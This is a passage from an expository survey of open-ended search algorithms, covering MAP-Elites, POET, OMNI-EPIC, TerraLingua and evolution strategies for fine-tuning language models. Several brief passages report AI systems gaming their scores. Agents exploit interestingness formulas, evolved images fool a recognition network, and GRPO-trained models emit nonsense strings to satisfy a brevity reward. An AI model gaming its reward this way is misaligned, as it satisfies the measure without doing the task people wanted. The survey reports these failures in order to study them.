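| Short, medium (speed 5) | Short, medium (speed 4) | Discarded, because the occupant is faster |
| Short, medium (speed 5) | Short, light (speed 4) | Replaces a robot with speed 3 |
| Short, light (speed 4) | Tall, light (speed 1) | Fills an empty cell |
| Tall, light (speed 1) | Tall, medium (speed 6) | Replaces a robot with speed 2 |

The fastest robot on the map now descends from the slowest. A search that kept only the fastest robot would have discarded both intermediate designs. Researchers call it *goal switching* when the child of one cell's champion becomes the champion of another cell, as happened in the last three trials.

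Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on the artificial retina described earlier, in which small networks look for patterns on the left and right. Their map had 512 × 512 cells, with the length of the connections along one side and modularity along the other. With the same number of evaluations, MAP-Elites filled more of the map than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, Lehman and Stanley's local-competition method or random sampling. It also found better single networks than the ordinary algorithm, even though that algorithm selected only for performance. Mouret and Clune published these results as a preliminary draft.

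Mouret and Clune also traced the champions' ancestry. Most champions had a parent in the same region of the map, but the full ancestry of four champions they examined passed through many regions. That alone does not prove that the detours helped. Mouret and Clune cite a stronger test by Anh Nguyen and colleagues, in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches that each concentrated on one cell. Those searches could not draw on useful designs from other cells.

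*Many-objective Optimization via Voting for Elites* (2023) reports similar evidence from a problem in which evolved images had to satisfy 14 objectives. The algorithm kept candidates that did well on different subsets of the objectives. Even when it stored only 50 candidates, it beat a simple single-objective search, and its performance relied on children moving to a different subset from their parents. How often this happens varies greatly between problems. When sounds were evolved to fit different categories in University of Oslo's *ICCC'24 update*, 63% of new champions had a parent that was the champion of another category, compared with 18% in earlier experiments with images.

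Selecting for diversity has also helped in robotics. In *Evolving Multimodal Robot Behavior via Many Stepping Stones*, Huizinga and Clune (2018) wanted one robot to handle several tasks, but a good training order is hard to choose by hand. Instead of following a fixed order, their algorithm kept many partial solutions, and it produced robots that could run, turn, jump and crouch. In another project, Clune and colleagues used quality diversity to help a damaged six-legged robot find a new way to walk within one or two minutes.

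Clune, Stanley and colleagues applied the same idea to Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with rewards so rare that most learning programs made little progress. Their program, Go-Explore, stores each new combination of location and possessions, along with the actions that led there. It repeatedly returns to a stored situation, tries random actions and saves any new situations it reaches. If it finds a faster route to a stored situation, it replaces the old route. Go-Explore beat the human world record, but it relied on a simulator in which the same actions always have the same result. This let it return exactly to a stored situation, which few real tasks allow.

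### Who chooses the dimensions?

In MAP-Elites, a designer must decide which differences between candidates matter. Height and weight are sensible features for a robot, but it is much less clear which features to choose for a mind. The designer cannot include them all, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of features. With ten intervals per feature, two features give 100 cells, six give a million and twenty give $10^{20}$. At a billion trials a second, trying one candidate for each of the $10^{20}$ cells would take more than 3,000 years. Using fewer, larger cells saves computation, but very different candidates then compete for the same cell, and stepping stones may be lost.

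Novelty search can spend time exploring differences that don't help solve the task. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the harder maze, so that robots could wander off into empty space. Each slightly different direction then counted as novel, and novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. Fitness-based search did no better, solving it in 2 of 100.

The number of dimensions was not the problem there, since a final position has only two. In the enclosed maze, Lehman and Stanley also described each robot by 200 recorded positions, or 400 numbers, and novelty search worked about as well as before. The walls limited what a robot could do, so it had to learn to steer around them to get anywhere new. However, Mouret and Clune cite work in which novelty search did badly in very large behaviour spaces. The difficulty seems to depend mostly on how easy it is to be different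 without becoming more capable. This is very easy for computer programs, which can print a new string of random digits every time.

A poor description of behavior can also hide the stepping stones. Lehman and Stanley tried describing each robot only by its distance from the exit, so robots in different parts of the maze could look the same. The success rate fell to 11 of 40 runs. Dividing the maze into just 16 squares did much less harm, because robots that were far apart still looked different. The search took about three times as long but still solved the maze.

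Rewarding diversity directly may not be necessary. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) divided a maze into regions and treated the reward an agent collected in each region as a separate objective. It then used lexicase selection, which considers the objectives in random order and keeps only the best candidates on each until one parent is left. An agent can therefore become a parent by excelling in one region, whatever its total score. With 16 or 64 objectives, this method outperformed MAP-Elites. But dividing the maze by location uses much the same knowledge as describing robots by where they end up. Like Avida, the experiment suggests that rewarding many kinds of partial success matters more than the choice of algorithm, and that someone still has to decide what counts as partial success.

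### Letting a model decide what counts as different

One response is to learn the features. *Open-ended search for environments and adapted agents using MAP-Elites* (2023) describes a system that evolves terrains together with creatures that walk across them. One version uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it. If the network reconstructs a terrain badly, the terrain is probably unlike those it has learned from, so the reconstruction error can serve as a feature of the map. This feature changes as the network learns, and the researchers hoped it would let innovation continue without limit. However, they tested the system only on walking, and people still decided that it should vary terrain.

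Another response is to evaluate candidates with a network that has already learned from human material. Nguyen, Clune and a colleague did this in a system they called an Innovation Engine. It had one cell for each type of object that a network had been trained to recognize in photographs, and it scored an image's fitness for a cell by the network's confidence that the image showed that object. This automated some of the work that Picbreeder's visitors had done by hand. A useful design also spread quickly from one type of object to many others, which Clune compares to the way the four-legged body plan spread among animals.

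*Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025) continues this work with sound. The long-term aim is an Innovation Engine that works without labelled examples or expert knowledge of the subject. The early versions depended on labels because each cell was a category that people had named, so they could find better examples of known categories but had no cells for new ones.

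A model used to judge results can also be wrong. Clune notes that image-recognition networks sometimes identify meaningless patterns as guitars or starfish with near certainty. An evolutionary search is likely to find such mistakes, because any image that gets a high score survives, whatever it looks like to a person. Replacing a hand-written score with a model's score can therefore bring deception back in another form.

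Testing strategies against opponents can make the test harder to game. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (2025) presents a version of MAP-Elites that evolves both sides of a contest and collects a variety of strategies for each. New opponents keep changing which strategies work, but both sides remain within a contest that people designed.

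## Generating new environments without end

Researchers in artificial life, who try to create living systems inside computers, encountered the limits of a fixed contest early. *Self-Organizing Intelligent Matter* (2021) traces much of the field back to Tierra, which Thomas Ray presented in 1991. Tierra's organisms were short programs that copied themselves in a computer's memory, sometimes with errors, and had no assigned task. *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) describes how parasitic programs nevertheless appeared and exploited the computing power of others.

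*Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* reports that Tierra and Avida, the world in which Lenski and colleagues rewarded logic functions, both produced a rich variety of organisms at first, but new kinds eventually stopped appearing. Ray had said that a system is alive if it replicates itself and evolves without end, and *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* points out that Tierra's creatures fail this test. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019), an editorial survey of the field, concluded that the open-endedness of biology was still out of reach and that nobody understood its mechanisms well enough to engineer it.

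One explanation is that Tierra and Avida protect each program's memory. They do this because in Core War, a predecessor of Tierra, programs could overwrite each other freely, which made long evolution impractical. *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2015) argues that the protection made programs robust but also isolated them, so they had fewer ways to affect each other. *TerraLingua* (2026) puts more weight on how simple the worlds are, since a grid of cells or a basic physics simulator contains so little meaning that organisms have hardly anything to build on.

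Clune thinks the main problem was that the non-living part of the world never changed. Researchers designed it by hand and hoped competition between the organisms would be enough. If he is right, the obvious remedy is to let the environments evolve too.

### POET

Brant and Stanley had already evolved mazes together with the neural networks that tried to solve them. A maze survived if at least one network could solve it, and a network survived if it could solve at least one maze. The mazes became more complex, but once a network had solved a maze, nothing pushed it to improve its solution. The system also discarded any maze that no network could solve yet, even if a network could have learned to solve it with a little practice.

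Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, tried to fix both problems. POET keeps a list of pairs, each made up of an obstacle course and a small neural network that controls a two-legged walker. The first pair is a flat course and a network with random weights. The program then repeats three steps:

1. **Mutate the courses.** A few numbers describe each course: the range of stump heights, the range of gap widths, the height and number of stairs, and the roughness of the ground. A mutation might make the gaps 0.4 units wider. A course can have offspring only once its walker scores at least 200, which usually means reaching the end. The program keeps a new course only if the walker's starting score on it is between 50 and 300, so that the course is neither hopeless nor trivial, and it gives priority to unusual courses. When the list is full, the oldest course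 drops out.
2. **Train the walkers.** Each walker practises on its own course. The training method is an evolution strategy with 512 trials per step.
3. **Transfer walkers between courses.** From time to time the program tests every walker on the other courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over. This is the goal switching of MAP-Elites, applied to courses that the program itself invented.

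One transfer shows why the last step matters. A walker had learned to shuffle along flat ground without standing up. On a mutated copy of the course with small stumps, it kept stumbling until, after several hundred rounds of training, it learned to stand up and jump over them. POET then copied it back to the flat course, where it developed a fast upright gait and scored 349, compared with 309 for the original walker after the same amount of training.

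In each of three runs, about half of the roughly 19,000 attempts to replace a walker succeeded. When the researchers switched transfers off, POET solved none of the courses in the hardest class.

Wang and colleagues tested whether such detours were necessary by training new walkers from scratch, with the same method, on courses that POET had generated and solved. A walker needs 230 points to solve a course. The best of five attempts scored 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps. Walkers lost 100 points for falling, so these had learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle.

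The researchers also tried a direct curriculum, which started with flat ground and gradually raised each obstacle towards the target. It often worked on the easiest of three classes of course but fell well short on the two harder ones.

The comparison favours POET in two ways. First, all the targets were courses that POET had already solved, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot guarantee reaching a target chosen beforehand. Second, the direct curriculum received only as many training steps as POET had spent on the successful walker's line of descent, which excludes the steps spent on unsuccessful branches. A full run could involve about 258 million trial walks (25,200 rounds, with 20 courses per round and 512 walks per course) and took ten days on 256 processor cores. The experiment is good evidence that some skills are much easier to learn by way of other problems, but it doesn't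 show that POET is an efficient way to learn a particular skill.

### Counting new challenges

The original POET could compare two courses only by their gaps, stumps and other listed features. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced POET*, wanted courses of any shape, so they generated the ground with a CPPN, a small pattern-producing network that HyperNEAT also uses. The CPPN takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. They then needed a test for whether two arbitrary landscapes differed in a way that mattered.

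Their answer was to compare how the walkers rank on each course. A walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy on flat ground and comes last, but the same gait carries it over high stumps, where it comes first. Suppose there are three walkers, and the program converts first, second and third place to 0.5, 0 and −0.5. If walkers A, B and C finish in that order on flat ground, the program describes that course as (0.5, 0, −0.5). A slightly bumpy course with the same order has the same description, so its distance from flat ground is zero. A course with high stumps that reverses the order is at a distance of $\sqrt{1^2+0^2+1^2} \approx 1.41$, and it counts as new because it tests a different ability.

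On the original course type, this measure took 82% more computation than the hand-made one to achieve the same variety and difficulty, but it can compare any environments in which agents can be scored.

Wang and colleagues also proposed a measure of continued innovation called ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A course counts if it was neither too easy nor too hard for the walkers produced so far in the run and some walker later solved it. The count stops rising if the system only repeats itself or produces impossible courses.

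The original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds, as the program ran out of new combinations of obstacles. Enhanced POET kept adding new courses almost steadily through all 60,000 rounds, which took 12 days on 750 cores. It slowed slightly after 30,000 rounds because harder courses took longer to learn. Direct training again failed on most courses from the middle and end of the runs, both with evolution strategies and a standard reinforcement-learning method.

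The researchers expect even this curve to flatten eventually, because a two-legged walker can physically cross only so many landscapes. They attribute the flattening to the walker's world and think the algorithm could continue without limit in a richer one, but an experiment with obstacle courses cannot test that.

### Worlds that could contain anything

An encoding that can only arrange gaps and stumps can't produce a door, a game of chess or a problem in mathematics. Clune calls an encoding *Darwin Complete* if it can express every possible learning environment. The name echoes "Turing complete", which describes a system that can carry out any computation.

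Clune's first candidate was the *Generative Teaching Network*, a neural network that produces the data or the environment from which a second network, the student, learns. The program tests the trained student on a real task, then uses gradient descent back through the student's entire training to adjust the teacher. Clune reports that these students learned to recognize handwritten digits four times faster than students trained on real examples, although the teacher's images were unrecognizable to people. In *Generative Teaching Networks*, Stanley and Clune (2019) also used the method to speed up architecture search. In theory such a teacher could generate whole virtual worlds, but the experiments covered only labelled data for a task that people had chosen.

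Clune warned that such networks might be too expressive, because the space of environments could be too large to search. Most settings of a large network's weights would presumably produce noise, from which nothing can be learned. He suggested keeping all environments inside a physics simulator, which would shrink the space and make the skills learned more relevant to our world, but would also exclude many environments. The same dilemma arose with learning rules in AutoML-Zero and the search for Lion.

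POET's filter removes impossible and trivial tasks but keeps pointless ones. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that spends forever arranging silverware in slightly new ways, each of which it can learn. Researchers have proposed many formulas for what makes a task interesting, but agents tend to find ways to score well on them without doing anything interesting.

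### Asking a language model what is interesting

Zhang and colleagues used a language model to judge which tasks were interesting, reasoning that people constantly write about what they find interesting or dull. They tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft. Fifteen of the tasks were worthwhile, such as making a stone pickaxe. Another 90 were repetitive, such as collecting a certain number of pieces of wood, and the agent was certain to fail at the remaining 1,023. The researchers tried three ways of choosing which tasks to practise, and counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

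| How the program chose tasks | Tasks learned | Worthwhile tasks learned (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By recent change in success rate | 55 | 9 |
| By recent change, avoiding tasks that GPT-3 judged boring | 82 | 14 |

GPT-3 did almost as well as a perfect judge, but the researchers had made the boring tasks by obvious repetition, so the model only had to recognize a distinction that people had built in. Spotting a stepping stone is harder, because a model that has learned common opinion may reject ideas whose value nobody has noticed yet, as with Picbreeder's alien face.

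Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, let language models write the environments as well. Python, the programming language they use, can express any computation, so a program in it could in principle describe any environment that a computer can simulate. Their system keeps an archive of tasks that agents have learned or failed to learn, and repeats the following cycle:

1. A language model looks at a group of similar tasks from the archive and proposes a new one in ordinary language.
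2. A language model writes the code for the world, the reward and the end of the task. If the code doesn't run, the model gets up to five attempts to repair it.
3. A language model compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it adds nothing interesting.
4. An agent that has already learned a related task trains on the new one, and further code checks whether it has succeeded.
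5. If the agent fails, the model changes the task or the reward and tries again. After several failures the task enters the archive as a failure, so that later proposals can avoid the same difficulty.

In one run, agents learned 16 tasks and failed at six, and the system discarded one as uninteresting. They learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, and then a bridge with both. When an agent could not cross a field of obstacles, the next version had fewer of them. In a study with 50 people, the automatic success check agreed with human judgement 72.7% of the time, so some of the recorded successes may be wrong.

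A longer run produced 200 tasks, including some with buttons, levers and moving platforms, which were absent from the three starting tasks. The researchers lacked the resources to train agents on these tasks, so they assumed that every task was learnable. The run therefore shows that a language model can keep proposing varied tasks, but it gives little evidence about whether agents could keep learning them.

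To measure progress, Faldor and colleagues added a condition to ANNECS: a language model must also rate the new task as interesting. By this measure, the system kept innovating for as long as they could run it, and it outperformed versions without the archive or without the judgements of interest. The comparison with the version lacking those judgements is partly circular, because a system that uses such a judge to select tasks should do well when a similar judge rates them. The full system also did better on a separate measure, based on how widely the task descriptions were spread.

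The language model makes the search feasible by limiting it to a small, familiar part of the space. Faldor and colleagues cannot rule out that the model reproduces environments from its training data, though they found no copies online and argue that copies would still be useful. Their system worked in only one physics simulator, so it was not yet Darwin Complete. They trained a separate specialist agent for each task, and the experiments don't show whether any agent became more generally capable. They also mention Genie, a 2024 project that trains a network to generate game environments directly, without code, but note that work of this kind creates levels without training agents or adapting the difficulty to them.

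### Sustained novelty in 2026

*TerraLingua* returns to artificial life but replaces Tierra's simple programs with language models. Its agents live on a grid and have no overall goal. They need food, die of hunger or old age, and can have offspring that inherit slightly altered personality traits. They can also write *artifacts*, pieces of text that remain after their author dies and that other agents can read, edit or destroy.

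The agents developed cooperative norms, a division of labour and attempts at government. In one run, an artifact contained an order for everyone to report to a certain place. Other agents soon published manifestos for independence, and a later decree included threats against anyone who collaborated without permission. In another case, notes about first meetings led to proposals for joint projects and eventually to a detailed plan for sharing energy. Later agents built on earlier texts, a kind of accumulation that older artificial worlds lacked.

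It is hard to know how much of this was new. Manifestos, decrees and project plans are common in language models' training data, so the agents may have been re-enacting human history more than inventing institutions. The models' weights also stay fixed, so only the texts around them can improve.

*Hash Chemistry* (Horiguchi and Sayama, 2026) went to the other extreme and removed all human knowledge. Its world is a grid whose cells are empty or hold one of 1,000 types of element. Neighbouring elements form a pattern. Each pattern is scored by a hash function, which turns any input into an arbitrary but repeatable number. The program picks two occupied cells at random and copies the higher-scoring of their patterns over the other, with occasional mutations. Patterns can be any size, so there are always larger ones to try.

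On a grid of 200 by 200 cells, new patterns kept appearing throughout 20,000 steps, but the typical pattern never grew beyond two or three cells. Three touching cells can form 20 shapes, and with 1,000 possible types for each cell, that makes 20 billion patterns, more than a run of this size could produce. The system can therefore produce new patterns at every step without producing more complex ones.

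Larger grids had the opposite problem. A single pattern took over in none of ten runs on a grid 300 cells wide, but in half of the runs on a grid 320 cells wide. The giant pattern then filled about 65% of the space. The program chooses contestants by picking cells, so a pattern that covers more cells gets more chances to copy itself, and the giant's success had little to do with its score. In small grids, the edges cut off a growing pattern before it could take over. When the researchers removed the edges by joining opposite sides of the grid, a giant took over in 29 of 30 runs, even on small grids. Patterns grew enormously on these edgeless grids, but variety fell. Horiguchi and Sayama conclude that "different facets of open-endedness need not coincide".

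### The dispute over measurement

Researchers therefore disagree about what to measure. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues, 2025) reports that some consider a steady supply of new forms sufficient for open-endedness, while others also require complexity to grow without limit. The small Hash Chemistry grids appear open-ended only by the first standard.

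López-Díaz and colleagues also criticize the existing tools. Bedau's activity statistics, which Geb passed, track how long the components of a system persist. Someone has to choose those components in advance, and the statistics don't detect when an old component acquires a new function. MODES, a newer set of measures, includes some that make sense only in Avida.

Their own measure, $\Omega$, applies to any system with a list of possible states. It is high when the system keeps moving between several long-lasting cycles of behaviour, and zero when the system settles into one cycle or produces pure novelty without ever returning to anything. They present it as a test of one aspect of open-endedness. In its present form it assumes a fixed set of variables, so it would miss an entirely new kind of thing, which is what people most want from open-ended evolution.

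Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object to definitions like that of Hughes and colleagues, which require output to be novel and learnable. An agent could meet both conditions forever without getting better at anything. Zhu and Van Roy ask instead how much an agent must know about its environment to do well. Let $\theta$ stand for the unknown facts about the environment and $A$ for the agent's choice of action. The *bit-equivalent* of an expected reward $\rho$ is the least information about $\theta$ that a choice must contain to earn that much on average:

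$$B_\rho = \inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)] \ge \rho} I(\theta; A)$$

An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep raising its reward so that the average bit-equivalent grows in proportion to time.

Many familiar problems fail this test. With 1,000 slot machines, specifying which one to play takes at most about 10 bits, which limits how much useful knowledge an agent can gain. Even with infinitely many machines, if their payouts are unrelated, the average bit-equivalent after a million plays is at most about 20 bits.

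Zhu and Van Roy also construct an environment that passes. It consists of an endless row of switches, each with a hidden value drawn from a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. At each step the agent turns on any finite number of switches and receives the sum of their values, plus noise. Most switches reduce the sum, but about 16% have positive values, and there are always more of these to find. A standard algorithm fails because it would turn on infinitely many switches at once, but a modified version keeps gaining useful information at a steady rate.

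This definition excludes trivial novelty, but the endless row of switches is also monotonous, because the agent keeps learning facts of the same kind and never meets a new kind of problem. The definition also requires a reward, which Tierra and *TerraLingua* do not have.

*TerraLingua* uses a separate language model, the "AI Anthropologist", instead of a formula fixed in advance. After a run, the model reads the records and describes the agents' behaviour, their groups and how the artifacts descend from one another. The agents never see its assessments, so they cannot learn to exploit them. But the researchers still had to set its categories and rating scales after looking at early runs, and something unlike anything in those runs might not fit them.

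## Evolving the weights of large neural networks

The evolution strategy that trained POET's walkers adjusted only small networks. Experiments have since shown that evolution can also search the space of a language model's billions of weights, at least when it starts from a model that gradient descent has already trained. Until 2025, most researchers assumed that evolution could not search a space with so many dimensions.

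### The update and what it estimates

An *evolution strategy* (ES), in the form now common for neural networks, keeps a single list of weights, $\theta$. At each step the program makes $N$ copies of the network, adds different random noise to each copy's weights, and scores all the copies. It then averages the noise, weighting each copy's noise by its score, and moves $\theta$ in that direction:

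$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon_i)\,\varepsilon_i$$

Here $F$ is the score, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. Each $\varepsilon_i$ is a list of random numbers, one per weight, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Programs usually subtract the average score first, so the weights move towards the noise of above-average copies and away from the noise of below-average ones.

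This formula contains no derivatives, but Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, explain that it estimates one. Let $J(\theta)$ be the average score of noisy copies of the network, which is a blurred version of the fitness landscape:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[F(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)]=\int F(x)\,p_\theta(x)\,dx$$

where $p_\theta$ is the bell curve centred on $\theta$. Only $p_\theta$ depends on $\theta$, and its derivative is $p_\theta(x)\,(x-\theta)/\sigma^2$. Since $x-\theta=\sigma\varepsilon$, this gives

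$$\nabla J(\theta)=\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}[F(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon],$$

and the update replaces the exact average with an average over $N$ samples.

The blurring helps when the score changes in jumps. Suppose a network has one weight and scores 1 if the weight is positive and 0 otherwise. At a weight of −1 the score is flat, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. With $\sigma=1$, about 16% of the noisy copies have a positive weight, so the blurred score there is about 0.16. Its slope is 0.24, so on average ES raises the weight.

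### The trouble with many weights

With $d$ weights, the noise has $d$ dimensions, and only one of them lies along the gradient. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, calculate what happens on a landscape that slopes evenly, if the program also rescales the scores to a standard spread. Each update then moves the weights an average distance $\alpha$ along the gradient, however many copies it uses. The sideways parts of the noise point in random directions and partly cancel, leaving a sideways movement of about $\alpha\sqrt{(d-1)/N}$. When $N$ is much smaller than $d$, the cosine of the angle between the update and the gradient is therefore roughly

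$$\sqrt{\frac{N}{d}}.$$

For 30 copies of a network with 3 billion weights, this is $10^{-4}$, so the weights move 10,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit of progress. Fisher's model of adaptation has the same problem.

Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017) measured the alignment directly in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They trained a network with 3,274,634 weights to recognize handwritten digits, a task for which backpropagation gives the exact gradient. With 10,000 noisy copies per update, the ES estimate had a correlation of 3.9% with that gradient. The formula gives 5.5% for 10,000 independent samples and 3.9% for 5,000 mirrored pairs. Salimans and colleagues' version uses such pairs, adding each noise vector to the weights in one copy and subtracting it in the other.

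Even with this poor estimate, the ES network recognized 96.99% of the digits after 2,000 updates, compared with 98.69% for gradient descent. Zhang and colleagues then added noise to the true gradient until it was as inaccurate as the ES estimate, and the learning curve was almost identical to that of ES. When ES perturbs the weights only slightly, it behaves like gradient descent with a very inaccurate gradient.

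### Millions of weights in 2017

Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI were the first to make evolution strategies (ES) work well on deep networks. They tested ES on simulated robots and 51 Atari games. It beat A3C, a leading reinforcement-learning method, on 23 of the games and did worse on 28. ES needed three to ten times as much playing experience to match A3C on most games, but it saved computation by skipping backpropagation.

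ES was also very easy to spread over many machines. If each machine has all the random seeds, it can recreate the noise that the others used, so the machines need to exchange only scores. A simulated humanoid learned to walk in 11 hours on one 18-core machine and in ten minutes on 1,440 cores.

ES has another advantage on long tasks. Reinforcement learning usually explores by choosing actions at random, so after a thousand actions it has to separate the effects of a thousand random choices. ES randomly changes the weights once, before the first action, so its gradient estimate does not become noisier just because the task has more steps.

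These networks were large for evolution at the time. The humanoid's network in the released code had about 167,000 weights, and the biggest networks had over a million. Salimans and colleagues argued that a network with more weights is not necessarily harder to train. Suppose a model predicts a number from some inputs, and we give it every input twice. It now has twice as many weights but is no harder to train if we adjust the noise and step size. Half of the directions in the larger search space raise the weight on one copy of an input and lower the weight on the other by the same amount, which leaves every prediction unchanged.

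*Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) tested a simple genetic algorithm on the same kinds of problem. For the Atari games, the algorithm kept a population of 1,000 networks, each with more than four million weights. In each generation it chose parents from the best 20, copied them, and added noise to the copies' weights, without using crossover or estimating a gradient. On 13 games it did about as well overall as evolution strategies (ES) and two reinforcement-learning methods.

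For comparison, the researchers generated networks at random and kept the best, using about as much computation as for the genetic algorithm. The best random network beat ES on three games, A3C on six and DQN, the other reinforcement-learning method, on three. One of them scored 3,620 at Frostbite, where DQN averaged 797 after more than a week of training. The genetic algorithm beat random search on every game, so selection helped. But good networks must have been fairly common near the starting point, which makes these games weak evidence about how well evolutionary search finds rare solutions.

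On the harder humanoid task, Such and colleagues used a population of 12,500, and the genetic algorithm took about 1,500 generations to reach a level of performance that ES reached in about 100.

Few researchers tried to go much further. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes a common belief that evolution strategies (ES) would not scale beyond a few million weights. One theoretical analysis had found that the difficulty of exploring by changing the weights grows with the square of their number. People who applied evolution to language models therefore changed only a small part of each model, in one case the 325 weights of the last layer. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) adds that researchers had long assumed ES needs thousands of noisy copies of the model per update.

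### Billions of weights and thirty copies

Qiu and colleagues, mostly at Cognizant AI Lab, tested this belief by using ES to tune every weight of language models with up to 8 billion weights. They used only 30 noisy copies per update. To save memory, their program stores random seeds instead of noise, adds the noise to one layer at a time, and subtracts it after scoring the copy.

The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The researchers compared ES with two reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO. GRPO has the model answer each question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average.

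| Model | Solved before tuning | Best reinforcement learning | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| LLaMA-3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| LLaMA-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

All methods could score the same number of answers during training. Qiu and colleagues tuned the reinforcement-learning settings separately for each model, but used the same settings for every ES run.

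In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded a model for short answers. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced strings of nonsense symbols, which were short but useless, unless the researchers added a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Models trained with ES did not do this, even without the penalty. The researchers suggest that ES is less prone to this problem because it rewards a neighbourhood of weights, and a trick that works for one set of weights will often fail in the noisy copies. That is plausible, but an experiment with one simple reward is weak evidence for it.

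Later comparisons generally support the claim that ES can tune large models, though they do not always show such a wide margin. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) found that ES and GRPO reached similar accuracy by changing the weights in different ways. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that GRPO did better on mathematical problems when the model had one attempt at each, while ES was more likely to produce at least one correct answer in several attempts.

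ES can also use scores that depend on several separate answers. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked a model a factual question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knew the answer. They rewarded it for being right and for judging its own knowledge correctly. The self-knowledge score of a model with 3 billion weights rose from 0.29 to 1.02, on a scale where 0 means guessing and about 1 means moderate ability.

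### Why thirty can be enough

The alignment formula counts all sideways movement as waste, but such movement does not always harm the model. If only 1,000 of a model's 7 billion directions affected its score, random movement in the rest would do no harm, and the alignment within those 1,000 directions would be about $\sqrt{30/1000}$, or 0.17, instead of 0.00007.

Qiu and colleagues suggested a similar idea as a possible explanation, citing earlier evidence that tuning a language model requires changes in relatively few dimensions. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* cites a 2026 study that found the landscape around a trained model curves in only a few dimensions. Park and colleagues traced most of their gains to a small share of the weight changes. These findings don't give an exact number of relevant directions, and 1,000 is only an illustration.

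Dailey and colleagues tuned a 7-billion-weight model over 500 updates, using 30 copies of it for each. Each update moved the weights about 15,000 times as far sideways as along the gradient. Random steps partly cancel over time, while steps along a steady gradient add up, so the ratio for the whole run would be lower, about 700 to 1 in the best case. The model got better at its task despite this sideways movement.

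The network improved even when all 30 of its noisy copies scored worse than it did. Salimans and colleagues had thought it crucial that some copies do better than the current network, but Dailey and colleagues found that progress can continue for long periods when none do. Suppose the current network scores 80 and three copies score 70, 71 and 75. The copies' average is 72, so the update moves towards the noise of the third copy and away from the noise of the other two.

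These scores are informative because, in billions of dimensions, all the noise vectors have almost exactly the same length. Moving that far from a good set of weights lowers every score by a similar amount, and the remaining differences show which directions are better. With the settings in these experiments, the update is only about an eleventh as long as the noise in a single copy. The drop in score from moving too far grows roughly with the square of the distance, so it is only about 1/120 as large for the update.

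Smaller noise did produce copies that beat the current model, but it slowed training. Scores also jump erratically when the weights change by tiny amounts, and if the noise is too small, these jumps hide the differences between directions. Moving a short distance towards the best of the 30 copies also worked, though not as well as averaging all of them. In the Sudoku experiment, the gain per update stopped growing at about 30 copies, because by then the random movement did little harm.

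Starting from a trained model also made small improvements easy to find in many directions. When tuning began, adding random noise to the weights changed the average score very little, and a substantial share of the noisy copies beat the original model. A network with random weights lacks existing abilities that small changes could bring out.

### Forgetting

Weight changes that are harmless for Countdown might still damage the model's other abilities. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) argues that Qiu and colleagues relied too heavily on one dataset and did not study this kind of damage thoroughly. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* describes tests on models with 1 and 1.5 billion weights in which ES caused significantly more forgetting than GRPO. The proposed explanation is that ES makes larger changes and spreads them over more of the weights.

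*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* disputes the explanation. In its experiments, ES changed the weights a lot, but under suitable training settings the models largely kept their other abilities. It attributes the earlier losses to small training sets, which let a model adapt too closely to a few examples. Both results could be right, since they come from different models and settings. The later work suggests that forgetting can be avoided, but someone using ES would still need to test for it.

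### EGGROLL and cheaper noise

Thirty copies may be enough for some tuning, but other uses of ES need far more, and scoring them is slow. Most of a network's weights are in large matrices. A layer with a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix $W$ multiplies its input $x$ by a million weights. With ordinary ES, each copy also needs its own million noise values, and the processor spends most of its time moving these numbers in and out of memory.

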